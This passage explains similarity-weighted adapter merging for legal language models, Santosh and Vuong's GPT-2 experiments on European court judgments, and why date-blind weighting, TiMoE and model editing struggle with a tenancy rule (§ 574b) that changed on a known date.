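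To process a new text, the system compares the text's embedding with clusters of the texts that each adapter learned from. If *d*ᵢ is the distance to adapter *i*'s nearest cluster, the adapter gets the weight

wᵢ = (1/dᵢ) / Σ (1/dⱼ),

and the system merges the adapters in those proportions.

Santosh and Vuong tested this with GPT-2 on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the human rights judgments, their method reached 2.46, compared with 3.22 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.45 for a method that keeps retraining on stored older judgments. The retraining method updates all the weights and uses 30% more training data, while their adapters amount to 0.8% of the parameters.

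This is an efficient way to follow gradual changes in legal language, but it is poorly suited to § 574b. The weights depend on similarity, not on the date. Two questions about an email, one from 2023 and one from 2025, have almost the same embedding. If the distances to the old and new adapters are 0.50 and 0.52, the weights are 0.51 and 0.49 whichever year the tenant means, and the system blends two incompatible rules.

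A developer could instead choose the adapter by the date of the facts, extracting that date as in RAG. The Civil Code would then need a separate adapter for each period between amendments, each with its own checked question-answer pairs. Old and new law could still mix because, as *TiMoE* (2025) warns, the frozen base model may retain knowledge from other periods. *TiMoE* avoids this by training separate models from scratch on text from each period, but doing so to keep a tenancy rule current would be very expensive.

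Santosh and Vuong also considered model editing, which changes specific weights to replace a single fact. They argue that it cannot keep up as courts gradually reinterpret the law. This objection is weaker for § 574b, where the legislature replaced one requirement with another on a known date. But if the edit overwrites the old rule, the model would still give the wrong answer about the email from 2023.
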